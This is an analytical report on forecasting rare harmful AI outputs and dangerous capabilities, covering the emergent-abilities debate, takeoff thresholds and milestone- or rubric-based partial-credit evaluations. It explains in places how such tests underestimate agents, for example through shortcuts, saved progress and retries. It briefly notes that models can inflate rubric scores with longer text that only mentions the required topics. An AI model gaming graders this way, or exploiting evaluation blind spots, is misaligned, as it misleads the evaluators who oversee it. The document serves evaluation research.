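Angell and colleagues also estimated such rates by altering the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give a certain answer, that answer counts one hundredth as much. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

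*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such access. It defines a series of increasingly extreme behaviours, estimates the probability of reaching each one from the one before, and multiplies these probabilities. If one response in ten is unusually long, one in ten of those is very long, and one in ten of those is extreme, the extreme case has a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 tests, Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often models produced runaway output. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

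In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had new models answer real conversations from earlier ones, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the predicted rates with those after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was an underestimate by a factor of 21, and the forecasts as a whole were no more accurate than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. They did better on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed most. Very rare failures are still likely to be missed, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

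The chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts is also hard to predict from a few. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, checked forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and requests for harmful content. The most common method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, often predicted success rates above 100%. Another method, which estimates how difficulty varies between problems, gave forecasts that were too low for large numbers of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues came closest to the true values by improving that estimate and using more of the test attempts on the hardest problems. Their method assumes that every attempt starts afresh, so an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the forecast, especially when a computer reports the result immediately.

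## Whether smooth progress rules out sudden danger

Many people find it reassuring that AI has improved gradually so far. They argue that if each model is only a little better than the last, a dangerous ability will first appear in a weak form, leaving time to respond. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a version of this argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which an imagined AI gains abilities such as persuasion and virus design with little warning.

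The case against this reassurance has three premises.

1. The underlying skill of AI models grows smoothly.
2. Harm depends on completed outcomes, and the chance of completing them can rise steeply as skill grows.
3. Developers test models only at intervals, and safeguards take time to build.

If all three hold, gradual progress does not guarantee a timely warning. This is weaker than predicting sudden danger, since a warning may still come. The assumption that skill grows smoothly is a concession to the optimists, and the argument holds without it. If skill sometimes jumps, testers have even less time.

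### Emergent abilities

Since at least 2022, researchers have disputed whether skill grows smoothly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale, then rises well above chance. Scale means the amount of computation used in training or the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

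One example of a sudden rise comes from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports accuracy on three-digit addition alone as 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The last two models differ in size by a factor of 13, so even a smooth rise would look like a jump between them.

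Experts can misread a model's failure. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance just by being larger, at 540 billion parameters, without the major changes they had suggested. A tester who sees a score of zero on a dangerous task could make the same mistake and conclude that the whole approach cannot produce the ability.

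The model size needed for an ability can also fall as data and training methods improve, so models that testers had considered too small may gain it. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) had not. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team later made it work on a model with 11 billion.

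### Jumps that come from the metric

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the way tasks were scored explained some of the jumps. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that it explained most of them.

Their explanation starts from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a digit). Average loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters they write

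loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = e^(−loss)

Suppose a model is given an addition problem whose answer has n digits, each one token. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^n, as for a task with n steps, and the expected number of wrong digits is n × (1 − p).

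The table uses invented figures for a five-digit answer and assumes that loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Wrong digits out of five | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

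The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start, while the share of correct answers stays near zero for the first two models. On a test of 100 problems, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero about one time in six. If the answer had ten digits, the last column would move down by one row, because doubling the length exactly cancels a halving of the loss.

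Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of digits to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. Testing on many more problems showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

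Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two metrics. One is exact match, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. If the right option goes from 24% to 30% while the most probable wrong option goes from 28% to 26%, the grade goes from 0 to 1. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced this multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable metric.

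The 92% is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends partly on how many of the tests use those two metrics. Berti and colleagues also object that edit distance may be a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also find the criterion for a jump too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of scores by the median step between neighbouring models and, according to the survey, counted only results above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10, or 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

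### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps persist when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues name four tasks from the 2022 study where this happens, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. Wei and colleagues had also pointed out that a strict metric cannot explain why the quality of a model's intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most direct reply to the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's training loss with its results on 12 tests. On eight tests, performance improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four (two exam collections and two sets of mathematical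 word problems), every model, whatever its size, did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then performance began to improve.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam collections with continuous metrics, and the tipping point remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before that point, but they argue that this improvement was not meaningful. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that gives 100% to a random option scores 1.5 on average. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions.

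Du and colleagues found that performance climbs gradually after the tipping point rather than jumping. Testers therefore get some warning once the climb has begun, but none from the exam scores before it. The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite one experiment in which even models with equal loss differed greatly on tasks unlike their training text.

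The tipping point on exams may mark when a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions, rather than when it learns the subjects. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance on MMLU, one of the two exam collections, jumps when a model learns the multiple-choice format. The mathematical problems are not multiple-choice, but Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on them.

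Zhao and colleagues explain the jumps differently, as a result of random variation between training runs. They trained the same small model many times, changing only the random seed, which determines its starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method of addition and those that had not. The share of successful models increased gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on luck.

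The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token. They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its upper layer and retraining it with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero on MMLU because they did not give valid answers. At 10%, the results split into two groups. Above 20%, all versions did about as well as random guessing or better. The results for a model three times as large did not split at 10%, and all its versions did roughly as well as guessing or better.

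The philosopher Vladimír Havlík holds that emergence is a real property of neural networks, whatever metric is used. His paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding that changing one starting value by one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as restarting it with entirely new random values. This sensitivity fits the results with random seeds, but it does not show that abilities have to appear suddenly.

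If large models behave in the same way, a failed test is weaker evidence about the next model than it seems. Suppose a training run has a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of producing a certain ability at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 25% chance of seeing the first three fail. The fourth will then probably succeed, and the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly. Nobody knows whether the largest models split into groups like this, because nobody can afford to train one 80 times.

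### Trends across thousands of models

The largest study of the question found no sudden rise from near-random performance on any of its twelve benchmarks. Berti and colleagues describe how Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores changed continuously but unevenly with model size, and the gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. On some benchmarks, scores fell beyond that point.

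Smooth progress across many models is good evidence against a universal size at which all models acquire an ability. It is weaker evidence that a single developer's next model won't jump, because pooling many models can hide their individual jumps. If 100 families of models each jumped from 0% to 100%, but at sizes spread evenly between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, their average would rise in an almost straight line.

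*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested and gives both sides in much the same terms as in 2023. But the two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, and both Wei and Schaeffer found that small models can improve on a task while their exact-match score stays near zero. On a few tasks, performance seems to start from chance even under gentler metrics, and how common this is remains open. It is therefore reasonable to assume that skill usually grows smoothly, but the exceptions make it harder to give warning.

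### Harm without partial credit

The mirage study's lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people could perhaps stop worrying about models with unpredictable emergent capabilities. But Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

The study offers some hope of predicting abilities, because a researcher who measures accuracy per digit can forecast when a model will start to get whole sums right. But the consequences can still change suddenly when measured skill improves smoothly. Researchers can choose how to score an addition problem, but not what counts as a completed bank transfer, which fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. In the table above, the model of relative size 100 gets more than three of the five digits right on average, but only 14% of its answers have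 every digit right, as a transfer would require.

So the smooth and sharp metrics can both be correct. Edit distance is a better guide to how fast skill is growing, while exact match is a better guide to what someone can do with that skill. If harm requires a complete result, exact match is the relevant metric, and the jump is a mirage only in the sense that someone with better measurements could have predicted it.

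Some harm increases gradually, without a threshold. A fraudster who writes slightly more convincing messages will probably take slightly more money. An all-or-nothing task also becomes easier to complete when it is easy to retry. A thief who knows that exactly one digit of a five-digit combination is wrong, but not which one, has only 5 × 9, or 45, combinations left to try. The chance of harm rises most steeply when a task has many parts, an error in any of them ruins it, and the attacker can neither find the error nor start again.

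### Thresholds in intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more ambitious argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book. They compare AI with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces an average of k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is slightly below 1 and grows if k is slightly above 1, even though individual neutrons behave the same way in both cases. After 1,000 generations, a single neutron has on average 0.00004 descendants if k is 0.99 and about 21,000 if k is 1.01.

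Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence that intelligence has a threshold of this kind. The human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same structure, and it reached that size in small steps. Yet humans can do things far beyond chimpanzees' abilities, such as travel to the Moon. They think AI could make a similar leap once it gains some missing ability, perhaps long-term memory, or once AI systems can build better AI systems.

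This evidence is weak. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that evolution did not select for the skills humans excel at, such as science. If it had, apes with smaller brains might have been moderately good at them, and the gap would look less sudden. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to far better individual brains. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is more than five successive 3.5-fold increases, and by their own account it did not take AI "all the way". Parameters and brain size are hardly comparable, but nothing in this record suggests that one more tripling would be special.

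The chain reaction also shows that a threshold can be predictable. As long as k is below 1, each starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. This total grows faster as k approaches 1, and the physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 knew to measure this growth, so they could predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that for intelligence nobody knows what to measure or how far away a threshold might be.

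They concede that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view, and that their main argument about superintelligence does not depend on its speed. They use thresholds to argue that people should act early, but that argument does not require a threshold in intelligence. As the p^n model shows, the length of a task is enough to make success rise steeply, without any unusual change in the model's skill.

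### Weaker versions first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI will probably transform the world gradually. Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and the worse version is easier. That version would transform the world, so the more capable one would arrive in a world already unlike today's. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" scenario is fast by ordinary standards.

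Christiano names nuclear weapons as the best counterexample. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so there was no useful bomb halfway between a chemical bomb and a nuclear one. Christiano thus concedes that there are thresholds in what a technology can achieve, at least where physics creates them.

AI Impacts considers such payoff thresholds, as when steadily improving boats suddenly let people reach the next island. It responds with an example in which a gun firing at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one firing just below that speed. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build it. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would not jump, although the gun's speed might. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical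 and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its main supporting case is nuclear weapons, which brought a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

This is a large concession for safety, because an atomic bomb destroys a city regardless of how much power a buyer gets per dollar. The economic reply also holds only if somebody expects the gain and pays for it in advance. But a model's ability to help an attacker is usually a by-product of general training, which ordinary customers pay for. The attacker pays the same subscription as everyone else, so the price does not rise to cancel the gain.

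AI Impacts also doubts that AI crosses a threshold when it begins to compete with humans, because people's skills and tasks vary. It expects no threshold even when AI competes with one particular person, unless someone has to choose between the two. But users often have to choose, for example between correcting a machine's draft and starting from scratch. Across many users, these choices add up to a gradual change, but that is little protection if one user can do great harm.

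Variation between attackers also helps because the first to benefit will be those with the lowest usability thresholds, and if their attacks are small, everyone else gets a warning. How well this works depends on how many people try. Suppose 1,000 groups each make one attempt a year with a 1% chance of success. About ten will succeed, and many of the failures may be discovered too. If only five groups try, there is a 95% chance that none succeeds that year. Once the chance per attempt has risen to 50%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five succeeds within a year.

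Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, the success rate on a given task takes about 19 months to rise from 1% to 50% if time horizons grow at the older pace, and about ten months at the recent pace. Weaker versions of the attack would exist during that time, but they might go unnoticed because there would be so few attempts. Small incidents are therefore much more likely to give early warning of common crimes than of rare and extreme ones.

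Sudden danger does not require a break in the technical trend. AI Impacts has seen no convincing argument that AI is especially likely to have such a break, though it considers the question open. Even if it is right, the chance of harm could still rise from 1% to 50% in less than a year. MacAskill also accepts that events may move very fast, over months to years. The disagreement about warning is therefore mainly about whether months of warning would be enough.

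### The time left to respond

If a developer tests a new model every four months and the chance of success on a dangerous task rises from 1% to 50% over ten months, only two or three tests will fall within that period. One of them may give a misleadingly low result, because of poor elicitation or because an unlucky training run produced a model that lacks the ability. Someone then has to act on the first worrying result, when the success rate is still low and the case for an expensive response is weakest.

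Some responses are fast once a government or company decides to act. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. But a company can do this only while it controls the model, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Other safeguards, such as repairing vulnerable software or preparing hospitals for an emergency, depend on many organisations at once. The essay treats the order as a sign that AI capabilities now advance far faster than the institutions that have to govern them.

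### Slow adoption and small groups

Slow institutional change can also be a reason for calm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities does. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view earlier in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which can change the world without behaving like a separate species. They argue that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

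For organisations, this fits the evidence from programming, where individual developers reported large gains while whole companies saw much smaller ones. It is less clear whether it applies to a small group that needs nobody's permission.

| Source of delay | Hospital | Small group planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from managers, regulators and insurers | Often months or years | None |
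| Proof that the tool is reliable | Required before use | Can find out by trying |
| New routines and training | Hundreds of people | A few people |
| Money, equipment and materials | Usually available | Often missing |
| Need to avoid detection | None | Constant |

The group avoids the delays that matter most in a hospital but faces two that a hospital does not. For an attack entirely on computers, money and equipment may be a minor problem, and the group could use a new model on the day of its release. Laboratory work would still slow the group down. Attackers may also fail to notice that a tool has become useful, just as the typists in the transcription experiments misjudged when to abandon the machine's text. This mistake could delay an attack, but defenders cannot rely on it.

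The danger from small groups requires only that a few people can complete something they could not complete before. It can arise even if the rest of society changes as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect. They contrast their position with the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to social change, but the danger does not depend on that belief.

Slow adoption could even make the danger worse, because the defenders are mostly organisations. A bank, a hospital or a water company has to approve, buy and test an AI tool before using it for protection, while an attacker can skip most of those steps. Kapoor and colleagues want society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks and call it the most neglected part of that work today. If they are right about how slowly organisations change, building that resilience has to begin well before any test detects a dangerous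 ability.

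## What partial-credit scores show and hide

A developer who waits for a model to complete a dangerous task will get the first warning late, so many evaluators also grade incomplete attempts. They count completed steps, measure how much human help the model needs, or grade its written plans against a checklist. These partial-credit scores can reveal progress long before the first full success, but a usable model and a useless one can get the same score.

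### Progress before the first success

Take the imaginary models from earlier that gain three percentage points per step every year, and give them a task of 32 steps. If each attempt ends at the first mistake, the average number of completed steps is

p + p² + p³ + … + p^32

where p is the chance of success at each step.

| Year | Success per step | Average steps completed | Full success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
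|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 | 83% | 4.9 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 2 | 86% | 6.1 | 0.8% | 92% |
| 3 | 89% | 7.9 | 2% | 78% |
| 4 | 92% | 10.7 | 7% | 49% |
| 5 | 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 6 | 98% | 23.3 | 52% | under 0.1% |

A tester who makes ten attempts a year has a 70% chance of recording no full success in years 0 to 3. Those results would show no trend to extrapolate, but the average number of completed steps nearly doubles over the same period.

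Developers cannot test all the time, so they need test results that show when a capability threshold is close. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that tests should ideally capture gradual improvement instead of only a pass or fail, and gives milestones as an example. ARC Evals (2024), the group now called METR, wanted a measure that is both continuous and "evenly-spaced", so that developers could forecast it and judge how near they are to needing new safeguards. Even spacing is harder to achieve, because the steps of a real task are rarely equally difficult.

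### Milestones and human help

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed several methods for estimating the chance that an agent completes a task. The simplest is to run the whole task many times and divide the successes by the attempts. At a success rate of one in 1,000, getting one success takes 1,000 runs on average, and each run may last hours.

If no run succeeds, the testers turn to milestones. They divide the task into stages that the agent has to complete in order, then start the agent at the beginning of each stage as if it had already finished the earlier ones. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate as

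P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

where P(M2 | M1) is the chance of completing the second milestone once the first is complete.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent completes each one 30% of the time. Its full success rate is 0.8%, and there is a 72% chance that 40 runs of the whole task will all fail. If the tester instead makes ten runs from each of the four starting points, there is an 89% chance of at least one success at every milestone, and the tester can multiply the four rates to estimate the full success rate.

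When an agent cannot get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measure how much help it needs. The model proposes several next actions, which the testers sort by the probability the model assigns to them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. Picking action number i counts as

log2(i × (i + 1)) bits of help

and the estimate treats it as an event with probability 1 / (i × (i + 1)). The first action on the list costs 1 bit and the third costs 3.6. Multiplying these probabilities over all the actions gives an estimate for the whole task.

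This formula penalises even a perfect agent. It gives the first suggestion on the list only a 50% chance, so an agent whose first suggestion is right ten times in a row gets an estimate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks and found that its estimates were consistently too low and correlated little with the actual success rates. In one trivial task, repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. The estimates are useless as probabilities, but the record of choices may still help testers see where an agent gets stuck, since a step that needs the ninth suggestion is probably harder for it than one where the first will do.

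If expert help also fails, Phuong and colleagues use the probability the model assigns to a solution written by a person. Most tasks have many solutions, and this method counts only one, so the true success rate could be many orders of magnitude higher.

### What forty failures can rule out

In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From these results, they gave an upper estimate of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in a single run. If the models had instead failed the whole task 40 times, a standard calculation would have ruled out only success rates above about 9%. The two bounds are not strictly comparable, but most of the difference arises because the first multiplies four small probabilities together.

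Someone who keeps trying can have a higher chance of success than the bound for a single run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this record of failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make with its chance of completing the task still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

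The difference is so large because an agent that keeps its progress needs just one success at each milestone, while an agent that starts over needs four in a row. A tester who reports 40 failures should therefore also report whether a real attacker could save progress between attempts.

Even the figure of ten depends on assumptions that the test cannot check. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and the prepared starting points must be at least as easy as the situations it would reach by itself. The attempts must also not share a hidden cause of success. If an agent either has the necessary insight or lacks it, an agent that passes one milestone is more likely to pass the next, so multiplying the separate rates gives too low a figure.

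### Subtasks and rubrics

Hacking benchmarks use a similar system. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions and adds a series of questions to each, ending with capturing the flag itself. It reports three scores.

- The unguided score is the share of tasks the agent completes without seeing the questions.
- The subtask-guided score is the share in which it captures the flag after working through the questions.
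- The subtask score is the average share of questions it answers correctly.

The questions can act as hints. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks without them and 17.5% with them, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with them. The subtask score therefore gives partial credit and also comes from a somewhat different test than the unguided score. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes how METR also used partial credit, scoring OpenAI's o1 on difficult tasks by the number of subtasks it completed, even when it failed the whole task.

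Researchers can check a partial-credit score against human judgment. In *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of agents in the video game Minecraft, people watched Claude Opus 4.6 play and rated on a five-point scale how well it completed each task. Runs in which a program detected every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs in which it detected none averaged below 3. The milestones track something people recognise as progress, but agreement at the two extremes does not show that reaching half the milestones means completing half the task.

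Written plans are harder to grade because a computer usually cannot run them. An expert or another model can mark a plan against a rubric, a list of items that a good plan should contain. Suppose a model writes a plan for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system. The plan scores 90% because it covers 18 of the 20 items in the rubric, but it also tells staff to delete the old records before they check the new copies, so the hospital could lose its records.

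A better rubric counts fatal errors separately, meaning mistakes that ruin the plan however good the rest is. The hospital plan would then get "18 of 20, one fatal error". If such errors occur independently and a model makes λ of them per plan on average, the share of plans without any is roughly e^(−λ). As the average falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, this share rises from 2% to 5%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The fatal error count therefore shows progress while almost every plan is still unusable, and it tracks usability more directly than the number of items covered does.

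Rubrics can also reward text that merely sounds right. If a plan gets a point for "addressing backups", a sentence that mentions backups earns it even if the procedure described would fail. A model can then raise its score by writing longer answers that mention more topics, without knowing more about them. Points that require a specific correct choice are harder to earn this way. A stronger check is to have people carry out the plans for a harmless task of similar difficulty and see whether high-scoring plans work more often.

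Multiple-choice tests have a related problem. As Gekker and colleagues point out, a model gets the same point whether it guesses the answer, eliminates the wrong options or understands the subject.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models attempt a 32-step task. Model A always completes the first 16 steps and then stops. Model B completes all 32 steps in half of its attempts and fails at the first step in the other half.

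| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of steps completed | 50% | 50% |
| Full success rate | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | 0% | 99.9% |
| Step at which failed attempts end | 17 | 1 |

Only model B is usable for someone who needs the whole task done. An attacker who can easily retry needs two attempts on average with model B, but will never finish the task with model A.

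In general, if a model completes m of n steps on average, its full success rate f can lie anywhere between these limits:

m − (n − 1) ≤ f ≤ m / n

When the lower limit is negative, the minimum is zero. A model that averages 31 of 32 steps therefore scores 97% but may never have finished the task, while one that averages eight steps scores 25% and may have finished it in a quarter of its attempts.

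This does not make model A safe. If step 17 is the only step it cannot do, a person who can do that step already has a usable tool, and a new version that learns it could go from a 0% to a 100% success rate on the whole task at once. If the model cannot do any of the last 16 steps, it is much further from completing the task. The average score is 50% and the distribution of completed steps is the same in both cases, so a tester has to start the model at step 18 to tell them apart.

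Steps of unequal difficulty distort the average even more. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of success at 31 of the steps and a 1% chance at the other. Its full success rate is 0.7%, wherever the hard step comes. If the hard step is last, the model completes 26.5 steps on average and scores 83%. If it is first, the model nearly always fails immediately and scores 1%. The same ability can look alarming or negligible depending on the order of the steps.

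Weighting steps by how long they take people helps only if time reflects difficulty. Gekker and colleagues note that some code-breaking challenges take people a long time just because a computer has to try every possible key. A more principled weight would be the logarithm of each step's success rate, because these rates multiply along a task and their logarithms add. In the example, the hard step accounts for 94% of the total difficulty on this scale, although it is 3% of the steps. But to calculate the weight, a tester needs at least a few successes at the hard step, and there may be none.

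### Other routes to the goal

Partial scores can also be too low, because an agent may reach the goal without completing all the steps its testers had in mind. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o failed to say which file contained one of the flaws but answered the remaining questions and captured the flag. It scored 80% on the subtasks, though it had achieved everything an attacker would have wanted.

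Højmark and colleagues measured the effect of such shortcuts. They gave agents based on GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 ten tasks, most of them exercises in programming, logic and mathematics, and ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. At first they counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. By that standard, nine of the ten actual success rates fell within the range the milestone method gave.

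When they then counted every run that ended with the right answer, seven of the ten actual rates fell outside the range, all of them higher than the method had estimated. In a scavenger hunt through files, the milestone estimate was 39%, but agents found the right answer 79% of the time. In another task, the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

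Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, which should have favoured the milestone method. They expect the method to do worse on more complex work, where there are more ways to succeed. This bias is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the agent look weaker than it is. Gekker and colleagues recommend that designers work out in advance every kind of output that would pass a test, and make sure that none is easier to produce than the intended solution. That may be possible for a small exercise, but hardly for a simulated company network.

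### How well partial scores predict later success

If all steps are equally hard, a partial score can forecast full success very accurately. In the imaginary series above, a tester in year 3 could infer from the average of 7.9 steps that each step succeeds 89% of the time. If the tester assumed that this rate would keep rising by three points a year, they would correctly predict a full success rate of 52% in year 6. If the later steps are much harder, the same calculation predicts success far too early.

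There is little direct evidence from real tests. Across the eight models in Zhang and colleagues' table, subtask and unguided scores have a correlation of about 0.76, so models that answered more subtask questions usually completed more tasks. But OpenAI's o1-preview, which had the highest subtask score at 46.8%, completed only four of the 40 tasks unaided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 43.9%, completed seven. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance. These models were also tested at the same time, and comparing them is easier than predicting how a future model will perform.

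More is known about forecasting benchmark scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they checked how closely a model's score on each question followed the amount of computation used to train it.

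In Schaeffer and colleagues' main example, scores on about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation when the score was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. That share fell to 40% when the score compared the right answer with the wrong options on offer, and it fell further when each answer was marked right or wrong. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% chooses correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, but wrongly if it puts all 60% on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will divide probability among the wrong options as well as how much it will give the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that variations in this division do not cancel out across questions.

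The Brier score, which gives credit for probabilities close to the right answer, did not solve the problem, so a gradual score is not necessarily predictable. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, but a step in a longer task may have the same weakness, because the agent must choose the right action over every plausible wrong one.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on 38 models. They fitted each method to earlier models and used it to predict the scores of later ones on six benchmarks. The best methods first predict a general measure of ability from a model's release date, then convert it into a benchmark score:

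ability = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ability + b))

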